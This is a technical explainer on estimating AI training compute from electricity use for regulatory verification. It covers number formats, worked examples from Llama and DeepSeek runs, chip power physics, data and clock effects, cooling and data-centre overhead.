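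Suppose a verifier assumes BF16 and estimates that a site performed 10^25 operations. If the operator trained in FP8, at the same utilisation and power draw, the true number would be 2 × 10^25 on H100s or B200s and 4.4 × 10^25 on Rubin chips. With FP4, it would be 4 × 10^25 on B200s and almost 9 × 10^25 on Rubin chips.

These are upper figures because developers usually keep some sensitive steps in BF16 or FP32 instead of the narrowest format. If 90% of the operations on a B200 use FP8 at half the energy and the rest use BF16, the average operation uses 55% as much energy as in BF16, so the same electricity supports 1.8 times as many operations. On Rubin, the same split gives a factor of 3.3.

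Utilisation may also change. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the American electricity research institute EPRI with the research group Epoch AI, notes that 8-bit training could in theory double energy efficiency. It adds that developers may not get the full benefit if models learn less well or the hardware sits idle more often.

### What real training runs achieved

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published nearly all the figures required for the calculation. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, mostly in BF16. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours and a rated power of 700 watts per chip.

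1. The chip energy is 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 700 watts, or about 7.8 × 10^13 joules (21,600 megawatt-hours).
2. Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by that energy gives 4.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule.
3. The H100's peak figure is 1.41 × 10^12, so the run achieved about 35% of it.

Meta also reported that its chips reached 38% to 43% of peak speed while the training software was running, and that more than 90% of the time went to effective training despite frequent hardware failures. Multiplying these figures gives about 34% to 39%, or a little more, which is roughly consistent with the 35%.

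The result is in model FLOP, so it already accounts for crashes and any recomputation. Hardware operations per joule could be noticeably higher.

The energy figure of 7.8 × 10^13 joules is also hours multiplied by rated power, not a meter reading. If the chips drew 80% of their rated power on average, they used 6.2 × 10^13 joules and performed 6.1 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. A verifier who applied the lower factor, which is based on rated power, to a real meter reading would underestimate the computation by a fifth. That factor should be used only with energy figures based on rated power, and meter readings need a factor derived from measurements.

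DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, should show the effect of FP8. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This agrees with EPRI's statement that the model needed around 10% as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B.

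DeepSeek reported that this main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. The H800 is as fast as the H100 in these formats but has slower connections between chips. At 700 watts each, the chips would have used 6.7 × 10^12 joules, which gives 4.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, the same as for Llama.

The switch to FP8 therefore did not change the conversion factor. DeepSeek achieved about 35% of the H800's BF16 peak, but only 17% of its FP8 peak. The likely reasons are the model's design, which sends tokens back and forth between chips, and the H800's slower connections. A verifier who assumed that DeepSeek achieved the same share of peak as Meta would have estimated 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the real figure, if they knew that DeepSeek had used FP8. If they had wrongly assumed BF16, their estimate would have been correct by coincidence.

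Meta reported similar data for the two Llama 4 models it released in 2025, Scout and Maverick. Both use 17 billion parameters per token. Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens using 5 million H100-hours, and Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens using 2.38 million H100-hours.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip energy at rated power (joules) | FLOP per joule | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
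| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^13 | 4.9 × 10^11 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^12 | 4.9 × 10^11 | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^11 | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^12 | 3.7 × 10^11 | 26% |

The highest factor is about one and a half times the lowest, although all four models trained on essentially the same chip. Scout and Maverick differ by about 15%, even though they have the same developer and the same number of active parameters. The developers were competent and wanted to train efficiently, so the range for AI training in general must be wider.

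Meta said that it used FP8 in its Llama 4 work and that training a larger model, Behemoth, ran at 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. That speed is 39% of the BF16 peak and 20% of the FP8 peak, and at 700 watts it works out to 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. The figure covers only the time when training was running, so it excludes time lost to interruptions.

These examples all used chips from the H100's generation. A verifier has to scale the results up for newer chips, and the available figures differ on how much. According to EPRI, the B200's peak speed per watt is about 62% higher than the H100's, which would raise Llama's factor to 7.9 × 10^11. Ardestani and colleagues report that the closely related GB200 delivers twice the H100's performance per watt, which would raise the factor to about 9.8 × 10^11. They credit faster networking and larger groups of tightly connected chips as well as higher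 peak speed, so part of the gain may come from chips spending less time waiting, which a specification sheet doesn't show.

### How fast the conversion factor changes

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. This figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which compares leading chips in 16-bit formats and finds that operations per joule doubled about every two years.

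The 40% figure is uncertain. EPRI reports that it is based on nine widely used chips and has a confidence interval of 30% to 60%. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a doubling time of three years for AI GPUs, or 26% a year. According to EPRI, that analysis covered more than 47 chips and is statistically stronger, but perhaps less representative of the chips that leading developers use. The improvement from the H100 to the B200 was about 27% a year, close to the slower rate.

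The step from the B200 to Rubin doesn't fit either rate if the format stays the same. In BF16, Rubin's peak is 1.7 trillion operations per joule, lower than the B200's 2.25 trillion. An unreliable power figure could partly explain this, but the servers also differ little in BF16. An eight-GPU Rubin server draws about 24 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA, which makes it only about 6% more efficient than a B200 server in that format. In FP8 it is 2.3 times as efficient.

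Over the nine years from the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit operations per joule grew by about 17% a year, while operations per joule in each chip's narrowest floating-point format grew by about 49% a year. Much of the recent progress therefore benefits only developers who can train in narrower formats, so a forecast of the conversion factor depends partly on how many of them are expected to do so.

A rule that limits training in megawatt-hours would allow more operations on more efficient hardware, although compliance could be checked with a meter reading and no conversion factor. At 35% of peak speed in BF16 and full rated power, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 10,200 megawatt-hours on A100s, 5,600 on H100s and 3,500 on B200s. Under a limit of 5,600 megawatt-hours, a developer could perform about 5.5 × 10^24 operations on A100s or 1.6 × 10^25 on B200s.

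The same limit would also loosen every year:

| Assumed improvement per year | Operations allowed by 5,600 MWh after five years |
|---|---|
| 26% (Epoch AI's older estimate) | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 40% (Epoch AI's current estimate) | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| 52% (EPRI's higher scenario, with a switch to 8-bit training) | 8.1 × 10^25 |

A regulator could lower the energy limit on a schedule. To hold the permitted compute constant, it would have to cut the limit by 29% a year if efficiency improves by 40% a year, or by 21% if efficiency improves by 26%. Errors in the forecast would compound. If the regulator plans for 40% and the real figure is 26%, then after five years the rule would catch runs as small as 5.9 × 10^24 operations. A better design might state the limit in operations and publish a conversion factor for each chip and format, revised as new chips come out. This would bring back the difficulties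 of choosing a factor, but everyone could see the assumptions.

Marketing claims about efficiency can't replace a factor for converting joules into operations. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times more tokens per megawatt for Rubin than for the GB200 on one particular model. That figure measures inference output, which also depends on memory speed and on how the software handles users' requests. EPRI makes the same point about NVIDIA's claim that the B200 was 25 times as efficient as the H100 for certain inference work, and recommends comparing peak speeds for large training runs.

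### When a site has more than one kind of chip

Many sites contain several generations of hardware. A site might be half A100s and half B200s, all working in BF16. "Half" could refer to the number of chips, the electricity they use or the computing speed they provide, and the choice has a large effect on the average operations per joule. The table uses peak figures, but its percentages would be the same if both kinds of chip achieved the same share of peak at their rated power.

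| What is split equally | True average (trillion operations per joule) | Error if the verifier assumes only A100s | Error if the verifier assumes only B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 1.16 | 33% too low | 94% too high |
| Electricity | 1.52 | 49% too low | 49% too high |
| Number of chips | 1.83 | 57% too low | 23% too high |

Equal numbers of A100s and B200s give the highest average because each B200 uses two and a half times as much power as an A100, so most of the electricity goes to the more efficient B200s.

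Suppose that the chips at a site draw 10 megawatts for 23 days, with the electricity split evenly between 12,500 A100s and 5,000 B200s. At 35% of peak, they perform about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold for systemic risk if all of them went into training one model. A verifier who assumed only A100s would estimate 5.4 × 10^24, and one who assumed only B200s would estimate 1.6 × 10^25.

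A complete list of the chips doesn't fully solve this, because the operator decides which of them to run. If the same site had used only half as much energy, it could have performed 2.7 × 10^24 operations on the A100s or 7.8 × 10^24 on the B200s, and its main meter would show the same total either way. If the B200s could also have used FP8, the upper figure might be as high as 1.6 × 10^25, nearly six times the lower one.

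Metering each type of chip separately removes most of this uncertainty. Operators normally fill a rack with one kind of GPU, so it is enough to meter each rack, or each power panel that feeds only matching racks. The verifier can then apply the conversion factor for that chip to each reading. If the only reading comes from a switchboard that feeds both old and new racks, the verifier would need to know how the power divides between them at every moment.

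## Allowing for the workload, the data and the clock speed

Two chips of the same model can use different amounts of energy per operation, even when they run the same calculation in the same number format. The factors derived from Llama and DeepSeek are therefore averages over particular workloads, data and clock speeds. Before a verifier applies such a factor to another site, it helps to know what changes it and by how much.

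### The switching-power law

A chip contains billions of transistors that act as switches. Each time one changes state, it charges or discharges a tiny length of circuitry, and this takes energy. Engineers write a chip's total power as:

P = αCV²f + P_static

- P is the chip's power in watts.
- α, the activity factor, is the share of the circuitry that switches in a clock cycle. It lies between 0 and 1.
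- C is the capacitance of the circuitry, meaning how much electric charge it holds per volt.
- V is the supply voltage, about 1 volt on a modern chip.
- f is the clock frequency in cycles per second.
- P_static is the power that flows whether or not the chip computes. Much of it is current that leaks through transistors that are switched off.

To get the energy per operation, divide the power by the number of operations per second. A chip that completes N operations in each clock cycle performs N × f per second, so:

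energy per operation = αCV²/N + P_static/(N × f)

The frequency cancels from the first term because doubling the clock speed doubles both how often the circuits switch and how many operations they complete, leaving the switching energy per operation the same. The voltage remains in the term and is squared, so raising it by 10% raises the switching energy per operation by 21%.

The second term shrinks as the chip performs more operations per second, because the same static power is spread over more of them. According to *Energy Calculus* (2026), an A100 draws 40 to 60 watts when idle and 300 to 400 watts at full load. Suppose its static power is 50 watts and each operation takes 1 picojoule (pJ) of switching energy. At 250 trillion operations per second, static power adds 0.2 pJ to each operation. At 25 trillion, it adds 2 pJ, so the total rises from 1.2 to 3 pJ.

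*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) matches the remaining variables to things an operator can change. The numbers being multiplied affect α. The number format and the distance that data travels affect the capacitance switched per operation, C/N. The clock setting affects V, because a chip needs more voltage to switch reliably at a higher frequency.

### How the data change the power

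A circuit uses switching energy only when its inputs change. If a multiplier receives one zero after another, the bits on its input wires don't change. Two random numbers differ in about half their bits, so a stream of random numbers keeps the circuit switching.

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured this effect on A100s in the Perlmutter supercomputer. They repeatedly multiplied two matrices (grids of numbers) with 16,384 rows and columns. Training consists largely of matrix multiplications, though this test used 64-bit numbers, which are common in scientific simulation but not in AI. The GPU drew about 239 watts when all the elements of each matrix had the same value and about 398 watts, 67% more, when the values were random. Random values also slowed it from 19.4 to 18.6 trillion FLOP/s, so the energy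 per operation rose by 74%, from 12.3 to 21.4 pJ.

They then filled half of each matrix with zeros and half with random numbers. When they mixed the two finely enough, the GPU drew as much power as it had for fully random matrices. A checkerboard of zeros and a single repeated number could also bring the GPU close to its maximum power. Power therefore depends less on the values themselves than on how much they change from one step to the next. The same comparison on an AMD processor gave a difference of only 19%.

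In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) tested FP32, FP16 and INT8, which are closer to the number formats used in AI training. They multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on a 300-watt A100 and changed the values in them. Power varied by up to 38%, while the running time for each format stayed constant to within microseconds. Sorting the values, drawing them from a small set or replacing some with zeros usually lowered the power. Selected tests on an H100 and a V100 showed the same trends.

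The effects can't simply be added together, because adding zeros to sorted matrices raised the power until 30% to 40% of the entries were zeros. Gregersen and colleagues suspect that the number of bits that flip explains most of their results, but they haven't confirmed it. Power tended to be lower when the numbers being multiplied had similar bits, with some exceptions.

More reassuringly for training runs, they found that changing the spread of normally distributed values made no significant difference to power. The parameters and activations of a large model are usually varied numbers rather than long runs of zeros, so the power used to process them should stay fairly close to that for random data, even as training changes them. A model that produces many zeros could be an exception.

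### What happens at the power limit

Gregersen and colleagues chose a matrix size that didn't consistently push the GPU to its power limit. A chip at its limit can't draw more power for more demanding data, so it throttles, meaning it lowers its clock frequency and runs more slowly. Throttling may explain the 4% slowdown that Bhalachandra and colleagues saw, since their GPU was drawing almost exactly its rated 400 watts.

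In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) report a much larger difference in speed, which they found by accident. They were comparing two communication systems for training mixture-of-experts models, and an identical matrix multiplication seemed to run faster with one of them. They discovered that one test used normally distributed parameters and the other used whatever was already in the GPU's memory. They then timed multiplications on a single B300, changing only the parameter values.

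| Parameter values | Eight multiplications grouped together | One large multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Random sign, same magnitude | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
| All the same number | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

With zeros, the grouped multiplication took 39% less time and the single one 21% less. Tao and colleagues did only one run, with five timed repetitions per case, and didn't record power or clock frequency, so they can't say whether throttling was the cause. They also varied the size of the matrices in a separate stress test that held B300s at their power limit. The median clock frequency fell from 1,174 to 960 megahertz and the speed from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion FLOP/s. If the power stayed at the limit throughout, the energy per operation rose by about 17%.

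A chip at its power limit draws the same power whether its data are easy or demanding to process, so its operations per second can change while the meter reading stays flat. Throttling can also begin almost immediately. In the *FinGraV* (2024) tests, the GPU's firmware cut its frequency after the first few runs of a large matrix multiplication.

### Moving data to and from memory

A chip also uses energy to fetch numbers and store results. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of AI chips, notes that this can take more energy than the arithmetic in many modern workloads. Kimpson and colleagues cite an estimate that accessing the chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as accessing memory on the chip itself.

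Fetching data adds less energy per operation when the chip reuses each number more often. Multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices in a 16-bit format takes about 17 billion operations and involves about 25 million bytes of input and output, or nearly 700 operations per byte. When a language model generates text for a single user, it uses each two-byte parameter for only one multiplication and one addition per token, or one operation per byte.

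If moving a byte takes 50 pJ (a round number for illustration), data movement adds only 0.07 pJ per operation to the matrix multiplication. It adds 50 pJ per operation to the text generation, many times the energy of the arithmetic. Most of the arithmetic in large-scale training resembles the matrix multiplication, but training also includes steps that move a lot of data for little arithmetic, such as updating the parameters. These steps raise the average energy per operation.

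### Clock speed and voltage

GPUs adjust their frequency and voltage automatically, which is called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS), and operators can usually set limits on both. *GreenLLM* (2025) approximates voltage as proportional to frequency, which makes switching power proportional to the cube of the frequency and switching energy per operation proportional to the square. Under this approximation, lowering the clock by 10% would cut switching power by 27% and switching energy per operation by 19%.

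Lowering the clock speed saves energy only up to a point, because the chip draws static power for longer during each operation and its voltage can only fall so far. *GreenLLM* ran a 14-billion-parameter language model on an A100 at different clock speeds and found that energy use followed a U-shaped curve, with its minimum at an intermediate speed. Where the minimum falls depends on the workload. NVIDIA's *Energy Efficiency GTC* (2024) shows measurements of six scientific programs and a language model on an H100. Power fell and running time rose as the clock slowed, but the curves differed between programs.

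Lowering the clock speed doesn't slow some steps, because the chip is waiting for data anyway. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) describes choosing a separate frequency for each small step of language-model training. On NVIDIA's A4000, a workstation card, this cut energy use by 9.56% without slowing training. Two honest operators could therefore train the same model on the same chips in the same time, but one could use about a tenth less electricity. The 80% power limit that Meta planned for its GB200s relies on the same physics.

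### Measuring several causes in one experiment

The experiments above each varied one or two things, on different chips. Kimpson and colleagues varied three at once on a single A100, which shows how the effects combine. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of operand values and two places to keep the data. Each test multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices repeatedly for about a second and a half, and they divided the energy used by the known number of operations.

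The six kinds of values ranged from all zeros to an artificial checkerboard in which every bit flips at every step. To vary where the data sat, they either reused one pair of matrices that fitted in the chip's cache or rotated through eight pairs that didn't, so the chip had to fetch them from main memory. To measure the effect of each cause, they held the other two fixed, divided the highest energy per operation by the lowest, and took the median of these ratios.

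| Cause | What they compared | Highest ÷ lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP32, TF32 (a shortened form of FP32), FP16, BF16 and INT8 | 13.5 |
| Operand values | Six kinds, from zeros to the checkerboard | 1.88 |
| Location of the data | Cache or main memory | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Not varied | about 1.5 (assumed) |

INT8 with zeros used the least energy, at 0.786 pJ per operation, and FP32 with the checkerboard used the most, at 19.5 pJ, or 24.8 times as much. Multiplying the three measured ratios gives 26.5. The two figures are close, which suggests that the causes act almost independently, so a verifier can estimate their combined effect by multiplying their ratios.

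Knowing the format removes the largest source of variation. The FP16 combinations ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, a factor of two. If voltage adds another factor of 1.5, the energy for one chip in one format can vary by a factor of about three. Estimating how much hidden work a dishonest operator could fit into that range requires a separate calculation.

The voltage figure has the weakest support of the four. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't set the clock on the computing cluster, so they assumed that voltage can vary by about 10% either side of 1 volt, which gives (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5. The location figure is small because these multiplications reuse their data heavily, and it would be far larger for text generation. The energy readings came from the A100's own counter, for which NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure.

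Changes in clock speed can also distort measurements of how data affects energy use. Kimpson and colleagues varied only the operand values, in FP16, and found an energy ratio of 1.83 between the most demanding data and the easiest. However, the chip automatically ran at its highest frequencies on the easiest data and its lowest on the most demanding. Higher frequencies come with higher voltages, so the easy data took more energy than it would have at a fixed clock speed, and the demanding data took less. The equivalent comparison in the larger experiment, where the clock speed was nearly constant, gave 1.94.

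The low end of the range comes from matrices of zeros, but no real training run consists only of zeros. Random and normally distributed values, the closest of the six to real data, used about as much energy as the artificial checkerboard. A verifier who calibrates with zeros would therefore get a badly wrong factor. In the FP16 test, zeros took 1.16 pJ per operation and the most energy-intensive values took about 2.12 pJ. At those rates, the 2 × 10^13 joules that a 10-megawatt site uses in 23 days would correspond to 1.7 × 10^25 and 9.4 × 10^24 operations respectively, which are on opposite sides of the EU's threshold.

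### Temperature and cooling

Transistors leak more current when they are hot, so static power rises with temperature. A hot chip may also have to slow down to avoid damage. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) describes how the H100 adjusts its voltage and frequency to its temperature as well as its workload. Better cooling lets the chip run faster and makes its transistors more efficient.

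*Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) compared two servers with eight H100s each, one cooled by liquid and the other by air. Under load, the liquid-cooled GPUs stayed between 41 and 50°C and the air-cooled ones between 54 and 72°C. In a two-hour stress test with 64-bit numbers, the liquid-cooled GPUs averaged 54 trillion FLOP/s each, 17% more than the 46 trillion the air-cooled ones averaged. When the researchers fine-tuned language models, the liquid-cooled server drew 1 to 1.5 kilowatts less and took no longer.

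Chip temperature probably accounts for only part of that power saving. The air-cooled server had eight fans and the liquid-cooled one had four, and the servers contained different processors. Those differences would affect power measured for the whole server but not for the GPUs alone. Only one server of each kind was tested, so some of the difference in speed could also come from variation between individual chips.

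### Differences between chips of the same model

*ClusterBench* (2026) explains that small variations in manufacturing change how fast each chip can run and how much current it leaks. The automatic clock control therefore runs some chips faster than others.

Small samples suggest that the effect is minor. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their key measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2% to 3%. Bhalachandra and colleagues found that power varied by less than 2% between three servers. Gregersen and colleagues saw power shift by up to 10 watts, about 3% of the card's rating, when their cloud provider moved them to what was probably a different GPU.

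Larger samples include worse chips and worse conditions. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, tested more than 90% of the GPUs in five large computing clusters. Performance within a cluster varied by 8% on average and 22% at most, and the slowest outliers took up to 1.5 times as long as the median GPU. Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, ran identical matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 of Meta's GPUs, from the V100 to the H200. Results varied between GPUs by 1.64% to 14.04%, depending on the hardware and the test. When they ran the same multiplication 1,000 times on one typical GPU, its time varied by 0.98% to 6.46%.

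Golden and colleagues also recorded why the clock speed changed during the repeated runs. In 76% of cases, the cause was a thermal limit set in software. Some of the apparent variation between chips may therefore come from where they are in the building and how well air or coolant reaches them.

These large studies mainly measured speed, and a slower chip doesn't necessarily use more energy per operation. If it draws the same power, its energy per operation rises in proportion to the slowdown, but if it also draws less power, the two changes partly cancel. Golden and colleagues found that A100s running the same test differed by 500 megahertz in clock speed and 140 watts in power, so some cancellation seems likely.

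### Measurements of whole training runs

A real training run combines all these effects with periods when the chips do little arithmetic. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They trained ResNet-152, an image classifier, and further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to answer questions about pictures. They also ran stress tests that kept the hardware as busy as possible.

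| Workload | Median power | Duration | Energy | GPU utilisation reported by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | – | – | – |
| ResNet, 512 images per batch | 4.68 kW | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh | 36% |
| ResNet, 4,096 images per batch | 6.26 kW | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh | 77% |
| Llama 2 | 7.92 kW | 8 hours | 62 kWh | 93% |
| Stress test, GPUs only | 7.97 kW | 1 hour | 8 kWh | 100% |
| Stress test, GPUs and processors | 8.43 kW | 1.3 hours | 10.5 kWh | 100% |

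The manufacturer rated the server at 10.2 kilowatts, but it drew at most about 8.4 kilowatts, even in the stress test. Multiplying the rated power by the eight hours of the Llama run would give 82 kilowatt-hours, about 30% more than the true figure.

The two ResNet runs differed only in batch size, the number of images the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Both went through the same 50,000 images 200 times, so they required essentially the same arithmetic. The large-batch run drew more power but finished in a fifth of the time, so it used a quarter of the energy. A verifier who derived a conversion factor from the large-batch run and applied it to the small-batch run would estimate four times the actual number of operations.

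Idle power explains less than half of the gap. At 1.86 kilowatts, the idle server would have used about 50 kilowatt-hours in 26.8 hours and 10 in 5.3 hours. Subtracting these amounts leaves 73 and 20 kilowatt-hours, respectively. The remaining difference must come from energy the server used while it was active but achieving little, for instance while the GPUs waited for the next batch.

A fourfold gap is probably an extreme case. The images measured only 32 × 32 pixels, so small batches used very little of the eight H100s' capacity, and a company paying for thousands of chips would notice the waste. Among large language models trained on H100-class chips in 2024 and 2025, the gap was a factor of about 1.5.

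High power doesn't guarantee a high rate of useful computation either. The Llama run drew almost as much power as the GPU stress test, which only multiplied matrices. The 93% utilisation in the table is the share of time the GPUs were running any program, even one that mostly moved data, so it is different from the share of peak speed.

Kimpson and colleagues found a related problem at a smaller scale. They took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted its main multiplications to INT8 and ran it on real text. Each additional operation used 2.54 or 3.21 pJ, depending on the layer's configuration, compared with 0.53 pJ for an additional INT8 operation on matrices of zeros. The values being multiplied explain only part of the difference, because a real layer also contains FP16 calculations and steps that mostly move data. Even a careful calibration using matrix multiplications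 alone would miss the energy used by those other steps.

### Which errors average out

Short-term fluctuations matter little over a long training run. Golden and colleagues recorded a training job on more than 64,000 GPUs in which the median step took 19.3 seconds. At that pace, a 23-day run has about 100,000 steps. Each step uses different text, but the numbers inside the model have similar statistical properties from one step to the next, so the effect of the data settles to a stable average.

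Random differences between chips also average out as the number of chips grows. If energy per operation varies with a standard deviation of 5% and the differences are independent, the average for 10,000 chips will typically be within 0.05% of the average for that chip model. But if the verifier calibrates on a single chip, that chip's deviation from the average carries over to the whole estimate. Calibrating on 25 chips would reduce the typical error from 5% to 1%.

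Slow chips also have an effect that doesn't average out. In synchronous training, all the GPUs must finish a step before the next one begins, so the fast ones wait for the slowest and draw power without computing. Adding GPUs makes it more likely that at least one will be slow at any moment. In the same job, the slowest 5% of steps took at least 21.6 seconds, 12% longer than the median. A factor measured on one server would miss this waiting time and overestimate the operations performed at a large site.

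Other errors last as long as their causes do, so measuring electricity use for longer doesn't reduce them. If an operator sets a lower power limit or clock speed, every chip may use less energy per operation for the entire run. Cooling may make a site less efficient throughout a hot summer. The model's design and batch size determine how much of the energy goes into arithmetic, and a model whose activations contain many zeros will use less energy per operation throughout training.

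A verifier can reduce these errors by running a sample of the actual training job on the same model of chip, with the same batch size, clock settings and cooling. The sample should use real parameters and data, because zeros or leftover memory contents could distort both power and speed. It also needs enough chips to reproduce the time chips spend waiting. If the operator shares those details honestly, the remaining error might be a few per cent, judging by the agreement between Kimpson and colleagues' A100s. If the verifier doesn't know the clock setting, the assumed factor of 1.5 for voltage remains, even if everything else is reproduced carefully.

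## Removing cooling, idle load and other overhead

A factor such as 4.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule applies only to the electricity that AI chips use while computing. A site's main meter also counts cooling, power conversion losses, ordinary processors, memory, fans, network switches and idle chips. A verifier has to subtract all of this before converting joules into operations.

The verifier can remove overhead that is proportional to the chips' power by dividing the total electricity by a fixed ratio, but has to subtract constant overhead, because its share of the electricity grows as the chips become less busy. Most kinds of overhead are partly proportional and partly constant.

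### Cooling and power conversion

Operators describe this part of the overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = electricity used by the whole site ÷ electricity used by its computing equipment

To measure power usage effectiveness (PUE), an operator divides the energy metered at the site's main feed by the energy metered at the inputs of the servers, storage and network equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, the site uses another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the equipment, mostly for cooling and for losses in transformers and backup power systems.

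The industry average PUE in 2026 was 1.52, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), but new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. Google reports a 2025 average of 1.09 for its data centres. At a site drawing 100 megawatts, PUEs of 1.52, 1.3 and 1.09 would leave 66, 77 and 92 megawatts for the IT equipment.

A single site's PUE can differ from its company's average. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* explains that the company counts only large data centres that have reached stable operation. A newly opened site may therefore have a higher PUE. PUE also depends on the cooling method. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* notes that using water on site often lowers PUE, since evaporation carries away heat that electric chillers would otherwise remove.

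PUE also changes with the weather. Google's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud* reports nearly the same PUE for one quarter (1.08) as for a full year (1.09), but those figures average sites in many climates. At Meta's GB200 cluster, Ardestani and colleagues tracked cooling and other mechanical power on one switchboard for the first ten months of 2025. This power rose in summer and, for short periods, exceeded the planned level, which was equivalent to a PUE of about 1.11 before electrical losses. A verifier estimating a 90-day summer run should therefore use the PUE from those 90 days.

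PUE also rises at low load if some of the overhead is constant. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts with a PUE of 1.2, and 10 of its 16.7 megawatts of overhead are constant. If the IT equipment's power falls by half, the PUE rises to 1.32. A verifier who kept using 1.2 would overestimate the IT equipment's electricity use by 10%.

PUE also depends on where the operator draws the line between equipment and building. NVIDIA's standard H100 server contains 12 fan modules, and the electricity they use counts as computing. If the operator replaced them with liquid cooling driven by the building's pumps, total electricity use could fall while the PUE rose.

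Losses are also easy to count twice. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* estimates that 20,000 H100s training for 90 days would use about 49 gigawatt-hours, assuming a PUE of 1.1 and a further 10% for power conversion and switching losses in the facility. The paper defines PUE to include power distribution, so the extra 10% probably counts some of those losses again.

### Processors, memory, fans and networks

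*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public breakdown of energy use in a working AI service. It covers text prompts to Google's Gemini assistant. The machines' power supplies gave separate readings for the AI chips and for the host, the ordinary processors and memory that run the chips. The researchers also recorded how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it sat idle. They then multiplied the energy by each campus's PUE and divided the total by the number of prompts.

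| Where the energy went (May 2025) | Watt-hours per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI chips | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other site overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The active chips used about 63% of the energy, excluding site overhead. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 watt-hours instead of 0.24 when they counted only the active chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres.

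These figures are for inference, and they exclude the data centre's network, which the researchers judged negligible for a text prompt. Training on thousands of chips needs a much larger network. Ardestani and colleagues expected the network that links GPUs in different racks to use 8% to 9% of their site's 150 megawatts.

Their power plan for a rack of 36 GB200s shows what else uses the equipment's electricity. The shares below are fractions of the rack's estimated power draw of about 56 kilowatts.

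| Part of the rack | Kilowatts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 34.6 | 62% |
| Switch chips that connect the GPUs | 9.4 | 17% |
| Ordinary processors and their memory | 3.6 | 6% |
| Losses in the rack's power supply | 2.2 | 4% |
| Storage, fans and small components | 1.1 | 2% |
| Everything else, mainly network cards, optical links and voltage conversion | about 5 | 9% |

Ardestani and colleagues say that GPUs typically account for more than 70% of a rack's power. Meta's plan gives 70% only if the GPUs' full 34.6 kilowatts is divided by the 49.2 kilowatts set aside for the rack, which assumes that the rack's parts would rarely all peak together. Adding the network between racks and the supporting servers, which Meta budgeted at 10% of server power, lowers the GPUs' share to between 51% and 58%. A verifier who meters racks therefore needs a different share from one who starts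 with the power of all the computing equipment on the site.

Some of this load barely depends on how hard the GPUs work. Meta's planning model treats network power, and the power of CPUs, fans and network cards, as constant for each rack. But CPU power can vary a lot. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) found that each CPU in the H100 servers it tested drew 64 watts when idle and 339 watts in a stress test. A CPU may be busy preparing data or storing part of the model while the GPUs wait, so its power can rise without any increase in the operations that a verifier wants to count. Fan power depends on heat, so it tracks the whole server's power more closely than the number of operations the server performs.

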